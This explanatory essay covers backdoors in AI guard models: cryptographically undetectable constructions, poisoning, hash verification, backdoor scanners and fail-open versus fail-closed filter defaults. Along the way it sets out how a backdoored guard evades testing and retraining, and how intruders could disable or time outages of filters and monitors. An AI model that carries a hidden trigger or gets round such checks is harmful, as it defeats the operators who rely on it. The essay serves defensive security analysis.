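The black-box result assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but digital signatures depend on the same assumption, so an operator who trusts signed files is already relying on it.

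### Why more tests don't help

The black-box design works for any classifier. The maker adds a signature check that runs beside the original model. An input signed with the maker's private key gets the verdict the maker wants, and every other input gets the original model's verdict. A buyer without the key can't write a test input that passes the check.

Random testing would take far too long to find the alteration. By the rule of thumb for known-answer tests, 95% confidence takes about 3/*p* items, so if one input in 2¹²⁸ carries a valid signature, the buyer needs about 10³⁹ tests. At a billion tests a second, that would take about 3 × 10²² years. Choosing the tests cleverly doesn't help either, because finding an input on which the altered and original models differ would mean forging a signature.

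This holds even when the tester has a clean copy of the model and can ask both the same questions. It also holds for someone who has seen the attacker's earlier inputs, since old signatures don't help anyone make a new one.

The proof limits what a tester can find in advance, but the attacker can still be caught during use, because a fraudster who wants a refund has to send a request that triggers the exception. A second guard from another maker, checking the same request, will probably flag it, as in the two-guard example. A clean copy of the original guard would also give a different answer from the altered one on that request, even though the copy is useless in tests.

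### Hiding the exception in the weights

Somebody who examined the model's internal structure might well find the added signature check, and Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide it. For the white-box result they used a much simpler kind of model, with one hidden layer:

*h*(*x*) = sign of Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*))

Here the *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* are random numbers drawn before training, and the *wᵢ* are weights learned from the data. An honest maker draws the *gᵢ* from a bell curve, while the malicious maker draws numbers that look the same but contain a hidden pattern. Adding the key to any input then reverses the sign of every cosine, which reverses the verdict.

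The maker otherwise trains the model honestly, on exactly the data the buyer supplied. To tell the two kinds of random numbers apart by any statistical inspection of the weights, the buyer would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. The team gave a similar construction for another one-layer network, based on a different hardness assumption.

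This design has a weakness that the signature design doesn't. The key is the same for every input, so anyone who obtains an altered request and its ordinary version can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. If the shops' provider keeps full requests in its log, it could uncover the whole scheme the first time it investigates a fraud.

The one-layer result doesn't automatically carry over to a guard such as Llama Guard 3, which has billions of weights that training adjusts repeatedly. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) has the same white-box goal for larger networks. Although the theorem is good evidence that no scanner will ever catch every backdoor, it is weak evidence that today's intruders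 can defeat a good one.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If detection can fail, a buyer might assume a backdoor exists and try to neutralise it. The 2022 paper examines three ways to do this and reports a serious gap in each.

The maker could prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training procedure. But the white-box design follows that procedure and corrupts only the random numbers, so the buyer would also have to supply or verify those numbers. Such a proof doesn't suit a buyer who is paying for the maker's expertise either, because the two have no agreed procedure to verify.

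A second possibility is to train the delivered model a little more to try to disrupt the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a maker can rewrite any neural network so that it gives the same answers as before but further training by the standard method doesn't change it at all. The rewritten network is similar in size and one layer deeper. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that backdoors also remained in practice when Anthropic tried a range of safety training methods on models that had them.

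The buyer could also run the model on many noisy copies of each input and average the results. This neutralises a backdoor if the random noise is much larger than the attacker's change to the input. A maker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that still works.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, went further. They compare their approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Their simplest illustration is a program *P* that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo *n*, but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and asks for

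(*x* + *u*) + (*y* − *u*)

with *P* doing each of the three calculations. The sum is the same, but *P* almost never receives the original question. All three calculations are correct at least 61% of the time, so repeating the procedure with fresh values of *u* and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The user never learns which inputs were bad.

The 2024 paper extends this idea to models in which an attacker has chosen the bad inputs. The defence doesn't need the model's weights and assumes nothing about the model that the buyer can't check directly. But the *correct* answers must follow a simple mathematical pattern. The proofs cover answers close to a linear or polynomial function, and a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees.

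Nobody knows of such a pattern for judging whether a message in ordinary language is an attempted fraud. A refund limit does follow one, but a company can enforce that limit with a fixed rule instead of a trained guard. So the method doesn't yet help with the component that most needs it. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work on real models.

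Less rigorous methods may be available sooner. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that training that perturbs a model's internal activations improved the removal of backdoors whose triggers were unknown. This result is not guaranteed to hold for models other than those tested.

### Exceptions learned from poisoned data

An attacker who can't change a guard model's weights may still be able to poison its training data. Banerjee and Aarne warn that poisoned examples leave "no obvious fingerprints" in the finished system, whereas security tools can flag a change to code. They cite Anthropic researchers' finding that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights.

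Defenders are better placed against poisoned data, though, than against the 2022 designs. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a backdoor can't have cryptographic protection if the secret rule reaches the model only through the labels on training examples. If an attacker can train a model to follow the rule using *m* labelled examples, a defender with *m* labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a model that follows it too. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the attacker's poisoning also fails.

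Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with the proof. The attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstruction rose together when the secret rule was easy, and both stayed at chance when it was hard.

The proof assumes the defender is given the examples, but a real company would have to find its own. The shops' provider would get most of its examples from frauds that had already worked, so it might pay out many false refunds before it could reconstruct the rule. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing a rule from noticing that one exists, and the result covers only reconstruction. The result doesn't apply to a maker who writes the exception directly into the weights or corrupts the random numbers, as in the 2022 designs.

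### Before or after approval

All of this applies to a buyer who has never had a clean model, which is the provider's position when a guard first arrives. Once the provider has approved a clean guard and recorded its hash, any exception an intruder adds to the file changes the hash, so comparing hashes reveals even the best-hidden backdoor as easily as a crude one.

This is consistent with the theorem. In the white-box case, the buyer has to judge whether a set of random-looking numbers could have come from honest training, while a company with an approved copy only has to check whether the numbers have changed.

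Fogel, Cohen and colleagues built a verifier that compares a model's files with a signed manifest before the model loads, and rejects the model if a file is missing, added or changed. In an appendix to *BADENGRAM* (September 2026), they report that it accepted a clean production language model. After they installed their alteration, the verifier rejected the model and flagged exactly the six altered tensors (blocks of weights).

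This model had a large memory table, which the alteration left untouched, so a check of the table alone would have passed.

A working hash comparison was bound to catch the change, so the list of what the verifier can't detect is more informative:

- a model that was already malicious when its producer signed it
- a compromise of the signing system or of the process that builds the model
- a change to the running model after the check.

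The theorem applies to the first and to any exception that an intruder slips into the build. Keeping signing keys offline reduces part of the second. The third happened to the controllers at Petro Rabigh.

Hash comparison is harder to rely on for guard models because operators retrain them often. Each time, the company has no trusted copy of the new version to compare it with. Retraining may change most of the weights, and the company can't tell from a new hash whether those changes include a hidden exception. An intruder who can't get past the hash comparison may only have to poison the training data and wait for the next update.

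The company can therefore protect itself best by securing the training data and the machines that train the guard model as carefully as the finished file. Running the old guard model alongside the new one for a while would also help, but their outputs would differ wherever the new one is better, so someone would have to sort through the differences.

### Scanners for hidden behaviour

A company can scan a guard from an outside supplier for backdoors before approving it. In February 2026, Microsoft released research on a scanner for models whose weights are available. It relies on the observations that models with backdoors tend to reproduce pieces of the data that planted the backdoor, that they attend to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the text, and that they often respond to an incomplete trigger. The scanner gets the model to produce memorised text, picks out suspicious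 phrases, and ranks them by how strongly each one produces the expected signs of a backdoor.

Microsoft says on its web page that its scanner has a low false-alarm rate, but gives no figures there. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner identified 36 of 41 altered models that gave a fixed response to their trigger, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models altered to write insecure code, which is a more variable behaviour.

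Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still correctly pass all 13 about 5% of the time.

The scanner also depends on the model reproducing its poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that assumption on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional franchise rather than a fixed phrase. Of 512 short texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have triggered it.

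Other scanners have had mixed results:

- Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, needed no access to the weights. They fed each model's output back to it as the next input, so that the text drifted towards the data used to fine-tune the model. This exposed backdoors in five of six models. Only 19.2% of attempts from a single starting prompt succeeded, so the method needs many prompts. Two of its alarms were false, but all six models had backdoors, so this doesn't give a false-alarm rate for clean models.
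- Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knows the hidden behaviour and wants to find what sets it off. A guard's owner is in roughly that position, since the behaviour to worry about is approving something harmful. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings.
- The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labelled clean models "suspicious" and left them for a person to review. During development, a harmless tutorial on a common text encoding was among the things that set off false alarms. The paper doesn't claim to have established how many backdoors the scanner would find in general.

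Most of these tests used models that write text, and a guard may be harder to scan. BAIT, which took first place in the language-model track of the TrojAI competition according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), searches for the attacker's desired response rather than the trigger. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes experiments on 125 language models, about half with backdoors, in which the forced responses were typically whole sentences. An unexpected sentence stands out, but the response an attacker wants from the shops' guard is "allowed", which is also the right answer to nearly every request it receives.

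A detector that monitors the guard while it runs may work better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple classifiers reading a model's activations could detect when a backdoor was about to take effect, with an AUROC above 99%. That is, a randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. However, researchers had altered these models under controlled conditions, and an attacker who expected such a detector might train the guard to evade it.

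### Results that would change this assessment

On present evidence, a company should treat a scanner's alarm as a reason to investigate and a clean result as weak reassurance. A large trial on guard models could justify more confidence. People who know how the scanner works would have to make the alterations, and the clean guards would have to come from many makers with different training recipes. If the scanner found nine in ten of the altered guards and raised no alarm on 299 clean ones, its false-alarm rate would very probably be below 1%. A company that approved a new guard every week would then investigate a false alarm at most about once every two years, which is little extra work.

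If a team planted an exception in a working language-model guard and handed over all the weights, and no scanner did better than guessing, then scanning before approval would not protect against a capable maker. The company would have to train the guard itself on data it controls, or run a second guard from a maker with no connection to the first.

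## What a system should do when a check fails

A scanner's alarm or a mismatched hash helps only if a person or a program acts on it. If the shops' verifier finds an altered guard overnight and only logs it, false refunds will go out until the office opens. The operator has to decide in advance what the main system does when the guard is missing or suspect. The system can fail closed, meaning it stops, or fail open, meaning it continues without the guard.

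### Stopping or carrying on

Failing open seems to do little harm if guards break only by accident. Suppose the shops' guard works 99.9% of the time and the service handles 1,000 messages a day. The guard is then down for about nine hours a year, during which about 365 messages arrive. If it normally blocks 0.05% of messages, failing open would let through about one message every five years that the guard would have blocked. Failing closed would stop that message, but it would also turn away the other messages that arrive during outages, about 365 each year.

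The calculation changes when attackers can time the outage or their requests. A fraudster who can crash the guard, or who notices that it is down, will send every false refund request in those nine hours. If the service fails open, an intruder only has to break the guard, rather than alter it subtly enough to keep most verdicts correct.

If a service fails closed, meaning it stops when a check fails, anyone who can break the guard can stop the whole service. A shop would lose some sales, but a system that passes on alarms from patients' monitors or translates calls to an emergency line could do more harm by stopping than by running unguarded for an hour. A car's controller can't safely switch off at motorway speed. Failing closed works when the system has a safe state to go to, such as holding a refund until a person reviews it. Many AI services have a safe state for some of their actions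 and not for others, so the rule can differ by action.

### What current products do

Several large providers fail open by default. Microsoft runs a content filter around the models it sells through its Azure cloud. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes, unfiltered. The response has the usual status code for success, 200, and the caller can tell that filtering failed only from an error message in the filter's results. Microsoft advises customers to check for that message. A customer can make its own service fail closed by discarding every response that contains the message, though an intruder on the customer's servers could remove this check.

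Google's equivalent, Model Armor, screens the prompts and answers of its Gemini models. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that the platform skips the screening and continues if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region. Google warns that unscreened text can get through as a result. Some configuration faults do stop a request, such as naming a set of filter rules that doesn't exist in that region. An intruder who deleted the rules would therefore probably cause visible errors. Switching the filter to inspect-only mode would be harder to notice, because the filter would still record violations but no longer block them.

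*Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, by the AI testing toolmaker Promptfoo, warns that an answer without a block signal doesn't prove that the screening ran. It recommends turning on logging and counting skipped checks separately from clean results.

OpenAI's Guardrails software library adds checks to a developer's calls to a model. If a check can't run, for instance because the settings name a model that doesn't exist, the library by default reports that the check found nothing and continues. OpenAI's *Quickstart* calls this "Fail-Safe Mode", although engineers elsewhere use "fail-safe" for a system that goes to a safe state when it fails. Developers can instead choose "Fail-Secure Mode", which raises an error. The default protects poorly against tampering, since one wrong name in a settings file would disable a check and the results would look as if the check had passed.

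The gateway company MuleSoft chose the opposite default for its connection to Amazon's Bedrock guardrails. If the guardrail fails or doesn't answer within five seconds, the gateway rejects the request with an error code, unless the customer has turned on the "Fail Open" option.

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, fails closed for only some actions. In its auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. In one error message, Anthropic tells the user that auto mode "could not evaluate this action and is blocking it for safety", so the user can distinguish a missing verdict from a decision to block the action. According to Anthropic, most file reads and edits inside the project folder don't go to the classifier, so they continue during an outage.

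Claude Code also has a weaker response for work that is already finished. If the classifier can't review a helper agent's report, the main agent still receives it, with a note to verify the work first. The helper's individual actions went through the same approval rules as the main agent's, which reduces the risk of passing on an unreviewed report.

### Old evidence and altered software

A check can also run but give a result that is hard to interpret. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes an emergency vehicle that approaches an intersection and asks a roadside unit for a green light. Before granting it, the roadside unit checks that it recognizes the vehicle's device and that its own software is unaltered. The team simulated the vehicle and the intersection but used a real microcontroller as the vehicle's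 device and a real Linux computer with a TPM as the roadside unit.

A verifier measures the roadside unit every two seconds, so its latest result can be two seconds old when the request arrives. At 110 km/h, the vehicle covers 61 metres in that time. Nikou and colleagues therefore calculate how long the decision may take,

*D* = distance to the intersection / speed

and require two margins to be zero or more:

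response margin = *D* − time from request to decision

freshness margin = *F* − age of the evidence at the decision

*F* is the maximum age of evidence that the operator will accept. The team set it equal to *D*, the time the vehicle had left when it made the request.

Suppose the vehicle is 50 metres away at 110 km/h, which gives *D* = 1.64 seconds. The evidence is 1.5 seconds old when the request arrives, and the decision typically takes 0.42 seconds. The evidence is then 1.92 seconds old, so the freshness margin is −0.28 seconds. The roadside unit should refuse the request, even though nobody has tampered with anything.

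An ordinary pass/fail gate can't distinguish old evidence from altered software. If it reads only the latest result, it grants the request on old evidence. If it also checks the result's age, it refuses in the same way as it would for altered software, so the operator doesn't know whether to look for an intruder. The paper's scheme instead gives one of four outcomes. The last column below, which is not part of the scheme, shows why the reason matters.

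| Outcome | Condition | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | Everything passes | None |
| Deny, integrity | The vehicle's device is unknown or the software doesn't match | Isolate the altered machine and keep the evidence |
| Deny, stale | The software matched, but too long ago | Measure again |
| Deny, late | The evidence is fresh, but the decision took too long | Look for an overloaded network |

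On the hardware, the system refused an unknown device and detected a changed file on the roadside unit. The team then calculated the outcome for 60 combinations of distance, speed and evidence age. The roadside unit could grant the request in 46 of them with a measurement every two seconds, but in only 24 with one every ten seconds, the longest gap the verifier allows. In the worst case at 110 km/h, the vehicle must send its request from at least 78 metres away with the two-second interval and 323 metres away with the ten-second interval. If the evidence were always fresh, 17 metres would be enough.

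The scheme makes refusals more informative, but it still refuses in all three cases. Nikou and colleagues assigned the outcomes afterwards from recorded results, and calculated the stale case without running it. The late case never occurred, and it couldn't have appeared in the results because, with *F* equal to *D*, any decision that comes too late also rests on evidence that is too old. The verifier ran on the computer it was checking, so an intruder who took over that computer could have ignored the verdict.

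If the operator treats a missing report more leniently than an invalid one, an intruder could exploit this by having an altered machine send no report, so that it just looks slow. The operator should therefore demand a new measurement as soon as the old one expires, and treat no reply within a short deadline as possible tampering.

### Outages that an attacker can cause

The roadside unit's refusal keeps the intersection safe, but it may leave an ambulance at a red light. An attacker could try to cause this by slowing the decision down, without forging any evidence. Nikou and colleagues did not attempt an actual attack, but when they flooded the network with about 17,000 messages a second, the average decision time rose from 423 to 539 milliseconds. Their seven measurements under load are good evidence that flooding slows the system, but too few to estimate reliably by how much. The slowest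 of the seven decisions took 656.2 milliseconds, just over the 654.5 available to a vehicle 20 metres away travelling at 110 km/h.

An intruder who wants to cause an outage in a large service would look for something that all the machines share, such as the verifier's list of approved hashes. If the intruder changes those hashes, every genuine guard will appear altered, and a service that fails closed will shut down. A careless engineer can cause the same outage by installing a new guard on every machine before adding its hash to the list.

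A limit on automatic shutdowns would contain both problems. The verifier might take up to 1% of the machines out of service on its own. If more fail, the additional failing machines keep running with their high-risk actions blocked until a person decides what to do. They shouldn't return to full service before then, since the intruder may have altered them all.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

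Suppose an operator checks 10,000 machines every hour, and 0.01% of the checks fail for harmless reasons such as a lost message. That gives

10,000 × 24 × 0.0001 = 24 false alarms a day

or 8,760 a year. If an intruder really alters one machine in that year, the operator has to find one real alarm among 8,761.

Investigating the alarms is a bigger burden than losing the machines. If each suspect machine stays out of service for an hour, an average of only one of the 10,000 is unavailable at any time. But if an engineer spends 15 minutes on each alarm, the alarms take up six hours of engineering time every day.

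Staff soon learn that such alarms are almost always false. An engineer who closed every one unread would be right 99.99% of the time. At Petro Rabigh, the operators dismissed the alarms that mattered. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the same habit "approval fatigue" and reports that users accept 93% of the agent's requests for permission. That figure alone doesn't prove users are careless, since most of the requests are probably harmless. Software doesn't get tired, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the classifier's block rate stayed the same however long a session lasted. However, a steady block rate doesn't show that the blocks were right.

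A second check on each alarm can reduce the number that engineers have to investigate. If it wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms, and its errors are independent of the first check's, 8,760 false alarms a year become about 88, which is few enough for an engineer to investigate each one properly.

A second check can also dismiss a real alarm. Claude Code's classifier has two stages, and the second rechecks whatever the first flags. In Anthropic's tests, adding the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The figures for missed actions come from only 52 real cases. Both stages read the same input and differ only in their final instruction, so the second adds more careful reasoning but no new information.

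When a guard has the wrong hash, a better second check would use a different source, such as a new measurement by a separate program and verifier. The operator could also send test inputs with known answers, but a pass shouldn't cancel the alarm, because these tests can miss an alteration that affects only a few inputs. The result of the second check should determine how urgently a person reviews the alarm, while software saves the evidence from the remaining machines and reinstalls the approved guard. If the same machine fails again the next week, a person should examine it regardless of the second check's result.

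### A graded response for the shops

For the shops' provider, a failed integrity check on one server could lead to four steps:

1. The payment system holds new refunds from that server, along with any unpaid ones that the server approved since its last good check. Customers can still ask questions and look up their own orders. The payment system has to enforce the hold, because an intruder may control the server.

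2. Customers' messages go to another server with a known good guard. If the servers reject old version numbers, the provider has to sign its fallback guard in advance under a number that they will accept. When a scanner has raised doubts about the approved guard itself, the fallback should come from a different maker.

3. The suspect server stays switched on but cut off from customers and the rest of the network until somebody has copied its memory, which a restart would erase. Copies of its logs go to storage where the server's administrators can't delete anything.

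4. An alert goes to somebody outside the affected administrator account, through a channel that the account doesn't control. An intruder with the administrator's login could delete a company email, and the intruders at Petro Rabigh altered phone numbers in the company's contact lists. The verifier could instead call an outside security firm on a number stored only on its own machine. It should also send a test message every day, so that the firm notices if the channel goes quiet.

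The server returns to full service only after two people approve it and somebody has found out how the change got in.

Because a false alarm only delays a few customers' refunds, software can take the first three steps on every alarm and reserve the phone call for cases where the second check also fails or can't run.
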